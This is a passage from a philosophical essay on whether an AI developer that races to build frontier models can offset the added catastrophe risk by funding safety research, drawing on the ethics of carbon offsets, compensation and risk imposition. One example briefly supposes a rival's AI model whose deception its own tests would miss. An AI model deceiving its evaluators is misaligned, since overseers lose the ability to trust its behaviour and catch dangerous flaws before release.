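The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why people shouldn't be allowed to cross one another's boundaries whenever they pay full compensation. A person's boundary here is the limit her rights place on what others may do to her without her consent. Full compensation leaves her no worse off than if nobody had crossed it.

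One of his answers concerns who gets the gains. Suppose Ann would sell her bicycle for as little as £100 and Ben would pay up to £300 for it. If they bargain, they will probably settle on a price in between. If Ben may take the bicycle and leave £100, he gets the whole £200 gain and Ann gets none of it. Similarly, even if D's safety programme leaves everyone as safe as before, D keeps the profits it made by endangering them.

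Nozick also argues that if the law allowed people to assault others as long as they compensated the victims, people would fear being attacked even if they were sure of getting the money. Many who were never attacked would receive nothing for their fear, and no single attacker could be charged for it because the general permission would cause it. But Nozick does not want to forbid every boundary crossing without consent. Some crossings frighten nobody, and getting everyone's agreement beforehand can be impossible or very expensive. He is willing to allow some of these if those responsible compensate the people affected.

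No sum leaves a dead person as well off as she would have been alive. Nozick notes that a rule allowing injuries only if someone pays full compensation would in effect forbid injuries that nobody can fully compensate. Money may make up for some of the family's loss, but not for the victim's. According to Christie, Feinberg thinks that if an attacker uses a child as a shield and the person under threat unavoidably kills the child, that person should pay compensation for the death. Such a payment may be right, but it cannot benefit the child or make the killing permissible. If the killing was permissible, it was because the defender's life was under threat.

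Perhaps D could pay people for the risk instead of for the harm. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the 2 percentage points of risk D added would raise each person's chance of dying by 0.2 percentage points. Suppose people would accept $1,000 for each extra 0.1 points. D would then owe $2,000 to each of 8 billion people, or $16 trillion. Some people would want more, and others would refuse at any price, so D would have to ask them first. D also could not safely wait to see whether the catastrophe happened before paying, because the catastrophe would kill many of the people it owed and might destroy D too.

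D could avoid paying such sums by lowering the risk again before any harm occurs, as long as it protects the same people it endangered.

### Duties to particular people

The philosopher John Broome divides duties into duties of justice and duties of goodness. People owe duties of justice to particular individuals, who have a right to what they are owed. Duties of goodness are duties to make the world better, and people can meet them by helping anyone. Broome counts the duty not to harm as a duty of justice, so someone cannot meet it by injuring one neighbour and protecting another.

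Broome nevertheless thinks that people can meet this duty by offsetting their greenhouse gas emissions. They can pay for trees that absorb as much gas as they emit, or pay others to emit that much less. He argues in *Climate Matters* (2012) that someone who offsets all her emissions does no harm by them, and therefore no injustice. It is also cheap. An average American could offset a lifetime's emissions of about 1,200 tonnes for no more than $6,000, or about 20 cents a day, according to figures cited by Stefánsson, in *Should I offset or should I do more good?*

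Stefánsson argues that the $6,000 spent on offsetting such emissions would do far more good elsewhere. He uses Broome's estimates of the harm, which imply that offsetting saves between six months and seven years of life in total, divided among billions of people. A malaria charity could save one or two lives with the same money, mostly young children, who would gain more than 57 years each.

Broome anticipated this suggestion. He says that someone who gave the money to a better charity would be acting unjustly towards the people her emissions harm, and that morality does not normally permit injustice for the sake of a greater good.

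This answer works only if offsetting prevents the injustice. Stefánsson argues that it usually doesn't, because the weather is so sensitive to small changes. A Sunday drive might help cause a flood in one country, and the offset might prevent a drought in another. The total harm may be no greater than if the driver had stayed at home, but the flood's victims are worse off because of her, and the offset did nothing for them. Similarly, someone who breaks Abel's window and then mends Beatrice's bike still owes Abel a window.

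Stefánsson allows for exceptions. If the driver paid her neighbour to cancel an identical drive, at the same time and on the same route, the offset might prevent the harm she would otherwise have caused. But most offsets are just good deeds for strangers, and he thinks donating to malaria charities is a much better way to do those.

He also considers an objection that Broome put to him. Some people think that even a walk could, in theory, disturb the air enough to cause a fatal storm. But a walk is just as likely to prevent one, and nobody thinks walking is wrong. If emitting and offsetting together also cause no harm on average, perhaps they are no worse than a walk.

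Stefánsson replies that there is much better evidence that emissions harm people, but he acknowledges that this also gives us more confidence that offsets protect people. He argues that even if emitting and offsetting is permissible, we still have a stronger reason to give to the malaria charity. That is a good reply to someone choosing between charities, but it doesn't challenge D's chief executive, who wants to show only that racing was permissible.

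Without some limit, the duty not to harm particular people may also forbid almost everything people do. Stefánsson cites an argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that ordinary acts such as going for a walk are very likely to harm someone in the very long run. This could be a reason to reject such a strict duty. Stefánsson notes that one could also accept the duty and conclude that nobody can meet it by emitting and offsetting, because nobody can meet it by doing anything at all.

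Stefánsson's paper concerns individuals who emit greenhouse gases, and he explicitly sets companies aside. His argument applies to D only in part. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, D's safety research protects mostly the same people that its racing endangers, as with the two neighbours who drive the same route. But a smaller catastrophe, such as an engineered disease that spreads through one region, might threaten quite different people from those the safety programme protects. The programme then does not make up for what D did to the people it endangered, and D has to show that the programme is at least a good use of money.

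Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing hundreds of millions of people will probably think that effective safety research is a better use of money than malaria nets. But then anyone with money to give has the same reason to fund it, including people who never took part in the AI race, and the amount they should give does not depend on how much risk they have added.

### Taking part in a harmful system

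The strongest precedent for D's side is Thomas Pogge's argument in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). Pogge argues that citizens of rich countries not only fail to help the global poor but take part in harming them, by upholding an international system that keeps people in severe poverty, for example through unfair trade rules and loans to dictators. He thinks these citizens can meet their negative duty without withdrawing from the system if they make up for their part in the harm by working to protect the system's victims and reform its rules.

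Pogge thus treats protection and reform as ways to fulfil the duty not to harm, whereas Ross and Gardner describe what people owe after breaking it. Pogge's view is attractive where one person's withdrawal would achieve little. Oskar Schindler, a German industrialist, ran a factory that used forced labour and contributed to the Nazi war economy, but he used the factory to save about 1,200 Jews. Few people think he should have closed it and emigrated.

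However, Schindler's case can also be explained without Pogge's theory. His workers would probably have been murdered if he had left, so keeping the factory open may have been justified as the lesser evil.

Pogge's claim applies only to harm done through shared institutions, so a burglar could not use it to excuse a burglary. The harm must be foreseeable and avoidable under some feasible alternative system. People have to direct their efforts towards the system's own victims or towards reforming it. They also owe more if they contribute more to the system or gain more from it, so a finance minister would normally owe more than a shop assistant.

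An AI race fits this description fairly well. No single company creates it, and each of the five racing labs in Gan's model could truthfully say that the danger would be just as great if that lab were not racing. On Pogge's approach, this would not excuse any of them for doing nothing. Each would have to protect people from other companies' systems as well as its own, and press for rules that slow the whole industry. Amodei's proposals for outside testing and limits on the speed of development are reform efforts of this kind.

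One objection to Pogge is that he stretches the idea of harm. Many poor people may be better off under the present system than they would be with no international trade, but Pogge compares their position with the one they would have under a fairer system that governments could have set up. If that is the right comparison, almost any failure to improve an institution could count as harming people, and Foot's distinction between harming and failing to help matters much less. This objection does not help D, because D raised the risk above what it would have been had D stayed out.

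Stefánsson discusses a similar argument about climate change. Since emitters cause the problem together, someone who buys an offset may be protecting people from a harm she is partly responsible for. He replies that the harm might have happened even without her emissions, which weakens any special duty she has to prevent it. There is good reason to doubt that this reply works for an AI race, because each of Gan's five labs could make it, and none of them would then have much of a special duty to reduce a danger they created together.

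A more serious difficulty for developers is that they chose to take part. Someone born in a rich country can hardly avoid involvement in its trade policy, but a company can decline to train a frontier model. The leading companies also have far more influence over the race than most citizens have over trade, so they resemble the finance minister much more than the shop assistant. If a company could leave the race without unreasonable sacrifice, and leaving would make the race less dangerous, it would be a more reliable way to avoid harming people than staying and trying to repair the harm.

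Timing is also a problem for D. Pogge's argument applies to people who make these efforts while they take part in the system. D got rich first and set up its safety programme later. Even if Pogge is right, D was failing in its duty for all the years in between.

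## Can a later good act make an earlier harmful act permissible?

Developer D's chief executive claims that the company's later safety programme makes its earlier racing permissible, so D has no wrong to make amends for. Philosophers have examined claims like this mainly about flying and eating meat.

### Removing as much as one adds

Carbon offsets are the most persuasive example. Broome (2012) holds that someone who offsets all her emissions does no harm by them. The molecules she removes are not the ones she emitted, but they would have warmed the planet just as much. MacAskill agreed in 2015, though Deigan notes in *Offsetting Harm* (2021) that MacAskill does not extend this defence to eating meat or committing adultery. He thinks a good carbon offset stops the emissions from harming anyone, whereas a donation cannot prevent the harm to a betrayed spouse.

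In *The Morality of Carbon Offsets for Luxury Emissions*, Broadhead and Placani (2021) defend offsets even for emissions that nobody needs for survival or a decent life. They imagine a passenger who takes her third holiday flight in three months, from Buenos Aires to Caracas, and offsets all the carbon. Her total emissions are the same as if she had stayed at home, so they conclude that she has fulfilled her duty not to harm.

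Their defence holds only if the offset works and counteracts the harm before it happens, rather than making up for it afterwards. Offsetting also cannot excuse acts that are wrong in themselves, such as treating someone with disrespect. Emissions are wrong only because of the harm they cause, and much the same may be true of racing. D's programme began before any catastrophe, so it also meets the timing condition, though only because D was lucky for several years.

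Deigan thinks offsetting can be permissible even though it doesn't prevent the original act from doing harm. He imagines a machine that is about to give an innocent person an electric shock. The machine's scale holds seven one-pound weights, and the more weight on it, the worse the shock will be. A passer-by can remove a weight only by adding one of his own or paying a large fee. He has a red weight and would prefer a blue one, so he puts his red weight on the scale and takes a blue one off.

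The red weight still presses on the scale and makes the shock worse than it would otherwise be, so Deigan thinks the passer-by has harmed the victim. But the victim has no more to complain about than if the passer-by had walked on. Deigan concludes that the rule against doing harm should be revised to forbid making a harm worse only when the agent doesn't also reduce that same harm by at least as much.

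This rule would help D if its racing and its safety programme affected the risk of the same catastrophe with the same victims, but not if the racing made an engineered plague more likely and the safety programme made a loss of control over AI less likely.

### What makes something an offset

Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* discusses Jeff, who calculates that a year of eating meat harms animals as much as a $200 donation to animal charities would help them. He would rather eat meat and give an extra $200 than do neither, so he does both each year.

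Jeff might hope that the donation makes it permissible to eat meat. Or he might accept that eating meat is still wrong, but hope that the donation leaves him no worse a person overall. In both cases, Foerster calls the donation an offset only if it meets three conditions:

- Harm: eating meat must still do harm even though Jeff donates. A parent who drops a child at football practice would act wrongly if he never came back for her, but collecting her does not offset anything, because leaving her there was harmless as long as he returned.
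- Avoidability: Jeff must be able to donate without eating meat. If someone can reach five people in danger only by stepping on a bystander's foot, rescuing them does not offset the sore foot.
- Motivation: Jeff must donate in order to offset eating meat.

D's programme might not count as an offset under these conditions. If D could fund it only with profits from racing, it fails the avoidability condition, and D would have to argue that racing was necessary for a greater good. If D set it up purely for publicity, it fails the motivation condition.

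A successful carbon offset seems to fail the harm condition. In a later blog post, Vacchablogga's *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019), Foerster sides with MacAskill and compares such an offset to mending a car's brakes before driving it. The repair prevents the car from causing injuries, rather than producing a benefit that outweighs them. If the comparison is right, the passenger to Caracas may have done nothing wrong, but her case can't show that Jeff may eat meat.

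Foerster also lists limits that a supporter of offsetting might accept. One is that an offset must go beyond what duty requires. Under this limit, Jeff cannot offset eating steak by not murdering anyone, even though the reasons against murder are much stronger than the reasons against eating meat. Similarly, an AI company could not count safety work it already owed, such as basic tests of its own models, as an offset.

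Foerster is more optimistic about offsetting blame. According to one leading theory, people deserve praise for a good act only to the extent that they do it for the reasons that make it good. Jeff deserves no praise if he donates purely to keep his moral record clean, but he deserves some if he also cares somewhat about animals. A very good act, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, could earn him enough praise to outweigh the blame for eating meat. By the same reasoning, D's safety programme might leave its executives no worse as people, even though racing was wrong.

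### Four kinds of offset

*The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting* (John, Askell and Wilkinson, 2024) classifies offsets by whom they help and how. In one example, Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot. Catching it before it lands is harm prevention, while paying her hospital bills after it breaks a bone is compensation.

Suppose Hiroki instead donates to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet. This offset is non-compensatory because it helps people other than Gemma, and on-target because it saves them from a similar injury. If he donates to UNICEF, the offset is also non-compensatory, but it is off-target because it helps people with different problems.

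John and colleagues argue that only preventing the harm can make the original act permissible, at least on standard theories in which more than the total of harm and benefit matters. The act remains wrong even if the victims are later compensated, as Gardner also argued. To test non-compensatory offsets, they describe a case called Arsonist's Indulgence, in which Marvin, who loves setting fires, burns down a house with a family of six inside. He then gives a fire-safety organisation enough money to prevent at least six similar deaths in poor countries. Marvin clearly acts wrongly, whether or not he donates.

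John and colleagues argue that, like Marvin, someone who flies and pays for trees harms some people and protects others, though the two cases may seem quite different. Like Stefánsson, they rely on the weather's sensitivity to small changes. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated that small errors in the large-scale weather pattern double in about three days.

Elson (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, illustrates the problem with three imaginary victims. If a traveller stays at home, a tornado hits Sumaiya in 2057. If he flies, Sumaiya escapes, but one tornado hits Jessica in 2027 and another hits Alex in 2087. If he flies and buys an offset, the offset saves Alex. There is one tornado, just as if he had stayed at home, but it hits Jessica instead of Sumaiya.

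Elson reports that Broome has given up his 2012 defence of offsets. Elson still defends them, arguing that they leave nobody at greater risk. But John and colleagues think this kind of defence would also excuse a mercenary who shoots into a crowd and then throws it a bulletproof vest.

John and colleagues argue that the traveller harms Jessica even though nobody could have predicted or traced the connection. They imagine a machine too complicated for anyone to understand, with a button that kills a random person in a nearby town. Anyone who presses the button harms the victim, however obscure the mechanism. And if obscure effects did not count as harm, emissions would not harm anyone either, and travellers would have nothing to offset.

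An on-target offset also has no clear advantage over an off-target one. A dead family gains no more from fire safety in another country than from vaccines there. John and colleagues suggest that people who cause a certain kind of harm should show publicly that they oppose it, partly to encourage others to act against it. That might give D a reason to fund AI safety instead of malaria nets, but it would not make racing permissible.

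### Five principles that conflict

Someone might still hope for a moral theory that permits a few non-compensatory offsets and condemns Marvin. John and colleagues argue that any such theory must reject one of five principles, all of which seem very plausible except perhaps the one that permits offsetting:

- Minimal Offsetting: at least one wrong act becomes permissible if a suitable non-compensatory, on-target offset follows it.
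- No Extreme Offsets: for at least one wrong act, no offset of any size would make it permissible.
- Non-Arbitrariness: if some offset can make a wrong act permissible, some offset, perhaps a larger one, can do the same for an act that is only negligibly worse.
- Transitivity: rankings of wrongs carry over from one comparison to the next. If a robbery is no less serious than a burglary, and the burglary is no less serious than a theft, then the robbery is no less serious than the theft.
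- Deontic Density: if one wrong act is clearly worse than another, there is a possible act whose seriousness lies between them.

Suppose Minimal Offsetting is true, and that a donation can excuse giving someone a paper cut. Deontic Density implies that a long series of acts connects the paper cut to mass murder, with each act very slightly worse than the one before. Transitivity ensures that these acts are consistently ordered by seriousness. Non-Arbitrariness implies that if an offset can excuse one act in the series, some offset can excuse the next. Repeating that step leads to the conclusion that some offset can excuse mass murder, which contradicts No Extreme Offsets.

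Deontic Density as stated is slightly too weak for this proof. Suppose wrongs could have any seriousness below 1 or above 2, but none from 1 to 2. Between any two acts that differ in seriousness there would be a third, yet no series of tiny steps could cross the gap. John and colleagues explain that they need only assume that the scale has no unintuitively large gaps, and the proof works with that assumption.

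They would give up Minimal Offsetting. They suspect that people confuse the judgement that someone who has flown should pay for trees with the judgement that paying for trees makes flying permissible. The first can be true even if the second is false. Few people would accept a donation to an anti-bullying charity as an excuse for punching a colleague, so rejecting offsets may be less strange than it seems.

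The other principles are also hard to give up. Without No Extreme Offsets, a rich enough arsonist could buy permission to kill. Without Non-Arbitrariness, a $10,000 donation might excuse breaking a colleague's arm, while millions of dollars would not excuse a very slightly worse break. There seems to be little reason to reject Transitivity, because people ordinarily assume that they can rank wrongs from least to most serious.

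Deontic Density is more tempting to reject, because some acts, such as murder, may be so much worse than all others that there is nothing in between. John and colleagues answer that risky acts fill the gap. An act with a 1% chance of being murder is less serious than one with a 2% chance, and so on up to certain murder.

That answer matters for an AI race because companies differ in how much risk they add. If safety spending can excuse a company that raises the chance of a catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, it is hard to explain why enough spending could not excuse one that raises it by 50 percentage points. A defender of D would need to say where the limit is and justify it.

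### Doing the good act without the bad one

Although consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, many have reason not to welcome offsets, because people who offset could usually do the good act without doing the harmful one. Jeff, for example, could give up meat and still donate $200. Like Moore, maximising consequentialists think people must always choose the best option, so they would condemn D's racing if D could have reached 8% without it.

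This verdict depends on comparing D's conduct with everything D could have done, whereas actualists compare it with what D would have done otherwise. Suppose D would not have funded any safety work if it had stayed out of the race. The risk would then have remained at 10%, the same level as after D races and runs its safety programme. If the extra danger in the meantime doesn't count, actualism permits D to race.

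But then D may race only because it is too indifferent to fund the research otherwise, while a more generous company that would have funded it anyway would do wrong by racing. Foerster notes that critics sometimes reject actualism because of results like this. John and colleagues add that actualism helps only if the agent is nearly certain not to do the good act otherwise and cannot just decide to do it now.

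Satisficing consequentialists require only an outcome that is good enough. If that means a risk of 11% or less, racing alone is impermissible because it leaves a 12% risk, but racing and then running the programme is permissible because it leaves a 10% risk. Foerster similarly finds that offsetting can work if the theory is applied to all the acts in a person's life together, but not if it is applied to each act separately.

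John and colleagues object that a fixed threshold would excuse far too much. If the risk were 1%, D could raise it to 11% for fun and do nothing wrong. They think a satisficer should instead compare an outcome with the others available. Racing raises the risk from 10% to 12% if D never runs the programme, and from 8% to 10% if D runs it whether or not D races. The increase is 2 percentage points in both cases, so if racing is wrong without the programme, it is also wrong with it.

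D might have a stronger case under a theory that judges acts by the rules that would do the most good if most people accepted them. Foerster points out that a milder rule might do more good than a strict one because more people would follow it. For example, a rule that lets companies race if they pay for safety might be better than a ban they would ignore. But it might be worse if it encouraged more companies to race.

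D's case is weaker under Kant's ethics. People have a duty to help others, but they need not help at every opportunity, so someone who has helped Gail may be free not to help Ben. Foerster thinks the duty not to harm others intentionally allows no similar freedom. D does not intend a catastrophe, but on Kant's view it would still have to show that its racing treats the people it endangers with proper respect. The safety programme can't show this because it is a separate act.

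A company that is determined to race still has reason to run the safety programme. Foerster recommends what he calls moral triaging to people who expect to fall short of their obligations, which means starting with whatever does the most good for the least effort. Jeff might donate first and never give up meat, but he would not claim that the donation had made eating meat permissible.

### Can people offset only small wrongs?

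Askell was more sympathetic to offsetting in *Can we offset immorality?*, eight years before her paper with John and Wilkinson. She imagined eating a steak and then giving $50 to an effective animal charity, which did more good than the steak did harm. One objection is that it would be better to skip the steak and still give the $50. Askell replied that, by this standard, skipping the steak and giving nothing is also wrong.

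Askell also doubted that the best option was the right comparison, because the person would not have given the $50 without eating the steak. Suppose a teacher has papers to grade and knows that if she goes to the cinema, she will fall asleep as soon as she gets home. Askell thinks the teacher should stay in, even though the teacher could see the film and grade the papers afterwards.

The first reply helps D only against maximisers, who think it is wrong to do less good than one could. Most people think a company that never enters the AI race and never funds safety research has done nothing wrong, even if it could have done more good.

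Askell worried that the argument for offsetting could also justify theft or torture if the offset were large enough. She concluded that, in practice, people could at best offset trivial wrongs, because committing a serious wrong and making up for it is rarely the best available choice. It would also be very harmful for society to accept such conduct, and people who get used to offsetting their wrongs will probably do more harm than people who try to avoid them. But she found it troubling that these reasons all depend on how the world happens to be. The later impossibility result makes her position harder to defend, because it connects trivial wrongs to grave ones by small steps.

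The blogger Scott Alexander replied to her in Slate Star Codex's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017) that "you can offset axiology, but not morality". Axiology is the study of what makes the world better or worse. He uses "morality" to mean workable rules that let members of a community trust one another. He thinks emitting carbon makes the world worse without breaking any such rule, whereas murder makes the world worse and also breaks one.

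Alexander thinks the size of a harm doesn't determine whether it can be offset. He doesn't object to building a power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year if its owner prevents 1.1 million tons elsewhere. Spitting in a stranger's face is much less serious, but he would be uncomfortable offsetting it with a donation to prevent other people from spitting. He makes an exception for enormous benefits, such as a cure for all cancer, and admits his theory is rather hand-wavy.

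This view can avoid the impossibility result because, if emitting carbon was never wrong in Alexander's strict sense, the offset doesn't have to make a wrong act permissible. But he has to accept that an act that seriously harms people may break no moral rule just because their community has no rule against it. That seems too lenient towards the first people to discover a new way of causing harm, who may include frontier AI developers.

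Even on Alexander's view, D could offset its racing only if racing betrayed nobody's trust. If D had promised to slow down, or if rivals had been holding back because they expected D to do the same, safety spending would not be enough. Alexander also concedes that meat-eaters may owe more than an offset to activists trying to establish a norm against eating meat. Similarly, D's racing would make it harder for people such as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* to establish a norm of restraint.

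### Is it better not to cause the harm?

Broadhead and Placani agree that it is better not to take the luxury flight, but do not think this makes the flight wrong if the passenger offsets it. Baras takes a stricter view in *Carbon Offsetting*, arguing that, other things being equal, emitting and offsetting is always morally worse than not emitting, and that people have a duty to cut their emissions significantly without relying on offsets.

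Much of Baras's case is about whether offsets cancel emissions. The carbon in fossil fuels would otherwise have stayed out of the atmosphere for 100 million years or more, while most of the carbon in a tree returns to the air within about a century. An offset may pay for a wind farm that someone would have built anyway, or protect one forest while loggers move to another. Offsets also usually take effect after the emissions, so the climate changes faster in the meantime. Baras accepts that people could in principle solve these problems by buying more offsets.

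Broadhead and Placani assume that the offset works, so these objections don't affect their argument. But Baras thinks that even a perfect offset would not be enough. He imagines people secretly adding a toxin to a reservoir, and thinks it is better to add none than to add some and remove the same amount, because adding it involves a person in harming those who drink the water. He concedes that involvement matters less than results, so emitting and offsetting could be preferable if it greatly reduced total emissions.

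Suppose instead that someone adds toxin and pays another polluter not to add the same amount. Baras thinks this counts for less than removing the toxin oneself, because the other polluter should have stopped anyway. The person who paid would still have to help compensate the victims. If he is right, D would get less credit for funding safety tests that its rivals had a duty to run. But the people those tests protect might not care who paid, and the argument is weaker if the tests would never have happened without D's money.

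Baras does defend offsetting against a common comparison to a thief who steals from one person and prevents a theft from another. The thief could have chosen not to steal, but if tiny disturbances change the weather, every way of living, even one that only removes carbon, will harm some people and spare others. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, a reply to Elson, maintains that refraining from emissions is still a defensible default. Baras's argument gives D little support, because D could have stayed out of the race, and doing so would not have pushed any rival to cut its testing.

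### Where safety spending fits

Suppose a company discovers that its new model would help users make a dangerous virus and removes that ability before release. This is harm prevention, like catching the brick. The company has good reason to do it, and if the fix works, the model will not harm anyone in that way.

But fixing its own model doesn't prevent the harm the company causes by racing. If the release makes a rival hurry, the rival's model may still be dangerous. To prevent that harm, the company would have to do something about the rival's model. For example, it could pay an outside laboratory to run the test the rival was about to skip, and persuade the rival to fix any problems before release.

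A company can also compensate people its models have injured. If a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose and a patient spends a month in hospital, the developer can pay the patient's bills and lost wages. The patient may have a right to that money, but paying it does not make the release permissible.

Research that protects other people is usually a non-compensatory, on-target offset. A grant for better ways to detect deception in AI systems might protect people from many companies' models without preventing any particular harm the donor causes by racing. Such a grant resembles Hiroki's donation to protect bricklayers' feet. A general gift to charity, such as Anthropic's gift of stock to a public benefit fund, would be off-target unless the fund spent the money on AI safety.

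The same research could prevent harm from D's racing if it reached the right company in time. Suppose D's racing leads a rival to release a model whose deception the rival's own tests would miss. If the rival adopts a method that D paid for and finds the problem before the model does any damage, D has prevented harm that its racing would have caused. If the method instead protects people from an unrelated model, D has helped them but prevented none of the harm from its racing.

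## Does offsetting work better for risks than for harms?

Once Hiroki's brick has broken Gemma's foot, no donation can undo the injury. Developer D seems to be in a better position, because so far it has only made a catastrophe more likely, and it can still reduce the risk before anybody dies. If people can offset risks but not harms, D's chief executive may be right after all.

In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) imagine someone who does something too risky to be permissible on its own, but who also lowers the risk to others by the same amount. They argue that this sometimes makes the person's conduct as a whole permissible. Much depends on the baseline, the situation to which one compares the person's conduct to tell how much risk it added.

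### Boats on a river

Berkey (2024), in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, restates Barry and Cullity's main cases. In the simplest one, a boater's trip releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, enough to cause one extra cancer death, on average, in the town downstream. During the trip, he also runs an extractor that removes 100 units. Barry and Cullity judge that he acts permissibly because the townspeople face the same risk as they would under the standard baseline, in which he neither goes boating nor runs the extractor.

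Now suppose the townspeople have already paid the boater to remove 100 units. He removes them, then goes boating and puts 100 units back. The risk is again the same as if he had done nothing, but he has cheated his customers. He already owed them the removal, so the right comparison is with the risk if he had removed the toxin and not gone boating. The actual risk exceeds this moralized baseline by one expected death.

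In another case, the boater's neighbour Ned plans a trip that would release 100 units. The boater pays Ned to cancel and goes boating himself. The river is no dirtier than if he had stayed home and let Ned go, yet Barry and Cullity think he acts wrongly. They compare the outcome with one in which neither man goes boating. On this attributional baseline, the boater gets no credit for stopping Ned.

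The extractor is a case of sequestering, which means removing as much danger as one has added. Paying Ned is forestalling, which means stopping someone else from adding the same amount. An air passenger sequesters if she pays for trees that absorb her share of the carbon, and forestalls if she buys other people cleaner cooking stoves. Barry and Cullity think sequestering often makes a risky act permissible, while forestalling usually does not.

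They apply these ideas to greenhouse gases, but the ideas also apply easily to D's percentages. D raised the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 12%, then brought it back to 10%. The risk would also have been 10% without D, so D passes on the standard baseline.

But suppose donors had already paid D for half of the reduction. D owed them that percentage point whether or not it raced, so the moralized baseline is 9%. The world ends up at 10%, so D misses the baseline by 1 point.

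Or suppose D lowered the risk by replacing a rival, perhaps by winning all its customers, and that rival had accounted for 2 of the original 10 points. The attributional baseline excludes both the rival's risk and everything D did, so it is 8%, and D fails by 2 points.

Barry and Cullity also use a fourth baseline that combines the other three. It matters for a company whose safety programme mixes different kinds of work, as the last row of the table shows. In that row, "clean-up" means protection against models already in use, such as repairing software that criminals could use those models to attack.

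| What D's programme consists of | Final risk | Standard baseline | Moralized baseline | Attributional baseline | Combined baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points of clean-up | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 points of clean-up, 1 of them already paid for by donors | 10% | 10% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 points from displacing a rival | 10% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| 1 point of clean-up, 1 point of clean-up that donors paid for, 1 point from displacing a rival | 9% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 8% |

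In the last row, D passes all three separate baselines because the final risk is no higher than any of them. But only 1 of the 3 points D removed can count towards the 2 it added, so D fails the combined baseline by 1 point.

The theory forbids only excessive risks, and a good enough reason can justify a small one. That is unlikely to help D, whose 2 points came to about 16 million expected victims.

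### Safety work that D already owes

Applying the moralized baseline requires knowing which safety work D would owe even if it did not race. Testing its own models is an awkward case, because D owes those tests only if it builds the models.

For that reason, tests of D's own models are more like a filter on the boater's engine, which reduces the toxin he releases, than like the extraction that the townspeople bought. D may take credit for them only once, when it works out how much risk it has added.

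Suppose D's entry would have added 3 points if it had released its models untested, and its tests reduced that to 2. The figure of 12% already includes the benefit of the tests. If D then counts that benefit as 1 of the 2 points that its safety programme removed, the programme has taken only 1 point off the 12%, and the risk is 11% instead of 10%. A company could make this mistake innocently by comparing its whole safety budget, tests included, with its contribution to the race.

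Other duties do not depend on racing. If D had promised a university money for safety research, it would owe the money even if it gave up AI. Hill, in *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, argues that many more duties are of this kind, because anyone who can remove a deadly danger without sacrificing anything must do so. If the boater only has to flip a switch to start the extractor, he should flip it whether or not he goes boating. The extraction then does not count in his favor, so even the simplest boating case fails the moralized baseline.

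Hill supports this with a more violent case. A gun fires ordinary bullets, but it also has a switch that dissolves deadly bullets other people have already fired. Its owner shoots recklessly near a crowd to see how it works, and he leaves the switch on long enough to save one person for each person he kills. He hasn't stopped anyone else from shooting, and the same number of people die as would have died without him, but he has clearly acted wrongly. Hill thinks Barry and Cullity must either condemn the boater too or excuse the gunman.

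The argument against counting a safety measure as an offset is strong when the measure takes little or no money or effort. For example, if D discovers that a rival's model gives instructions for making a deadly virus, D can warn the rival by email, and should do so even if D has never added to anyone's risk. Much more of a programme that costs billions could count as an offset, because most people think the duty to help strangers has limits.

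Hill has another objection, which applies even if the offset is expensive. He imagines three buttons. The first gives the person who presses it as much pleasure as a martini. The second gives the same pleasure but causes one expected cancer death in a nearby community. The third prevents one expected death, and the person can press it together with either of the others. Pressing the second and third buttons leaves the number of expected deaths unchanged, but Hill argues that it is wrong because the first button gives the same pleasure without causing an expected death.

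To accept this, someone need only think that nobody may impose a serious risk for a small benefit. They don't have to think that people must always do as much good as they can. D's executives would answer that racing brings them much more than a martini. But if they could earn nearly as much by selling models well behind the frontier, the extra benefit of racing is small compared with the risk they impose.

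### Paying others not to add danger

Much safety spending works by changing what other companies do, as when a rival adopts a test for deception that D paid for. This resembles supplying cleaner stoves, which counts as forestalling, so D would get no credit for it on the attributional baseline. If that is right, some of the most useful work a developer can fund would not count as offsetting under Barry and Cullity's theory.

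Berkey thinks the theory is too strict. He imagines a river that already contains 1,000 units of toxin. The boater's trip will add 100, and so will Ned's unless someone pays him $50 to cancel it. Removing toxin costs $1 a unit. The boater could spend $100 on removal, or he could pay Ned $50 and do nothing else. Either choice would leave 1,100 units in the river. If he instead paid Ned $50 and spent another $50 on removal, only 1,050 would remain.

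The townspeople would prefer 1,050 units. But the attributional baseline is 1,000, so the theory forbids the option that is best for them and permits the boater to spend the same $100 in a way that leaves the river dirtier.

Berkey still thinks there is something wrong with paying Ned $50 and going boating. The boater would be using Ned's bad intentions to get a cheaper trip. Other people's bad intentions can sometimes make it permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong, as when a bystander injures an attacker. But the bystander does it for the victim's sake, while the boater just wants to go boating.

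Berkey therefore proposes that people who impose a risk must spend at least as much as it would cost to remove all of it by sequestering, and should use the money in whatever way lowers the total risk most. Suppose D could remove 2 points by clean-up for $10 billion, or by giving its rivals better tests for $4 billion. Under this rule, D must still spend the full $10 billion. It should buy the tests and spend the other $6 billion on clean-up, which would remove a further 1.2 points if the cost per point stayed the same. The risk would then fall to 8.8%.

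This seems fairer to D and better for everyone else. But if the boater cannot extract the toxin, Berkey thinks it would be wrong for him to go boating at all, even if he pays Ned to stay at home. D may be in the same position with some of the gravest dangers. A company can repair software after someone else has released a model that is good at hacking, but if someone has released an AI system that nobody can control, there may be nothing D could buy to remove the danger. Under Berkey's rule, stopping other companies from making similar systems would then not make D's contribution to that danger permissible.

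Berkey also argues that carbon offsets are cheap partly because few people buy them. If everyone who should offset did so, they would soon use up the cheapest opportunities and the price would rise. He thinks people should pay that higher price now, because otherwise they benefit from others' failure to do their part. Similarly, D may find cheap safety projects only because its rivals have left them undone. If all frontier developers had to offset their contributions, the cheap projects would run out, so D should pay more than it actually costs to remove 2 points.

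### Who bears the risk

Stefánsson also raises his objection about different victims against Barry and Cullity. He argues that even if emitting and offsetting leaves the total risk unchanged, it makes some people more likely to suffer harm they would otherwise have escaped.

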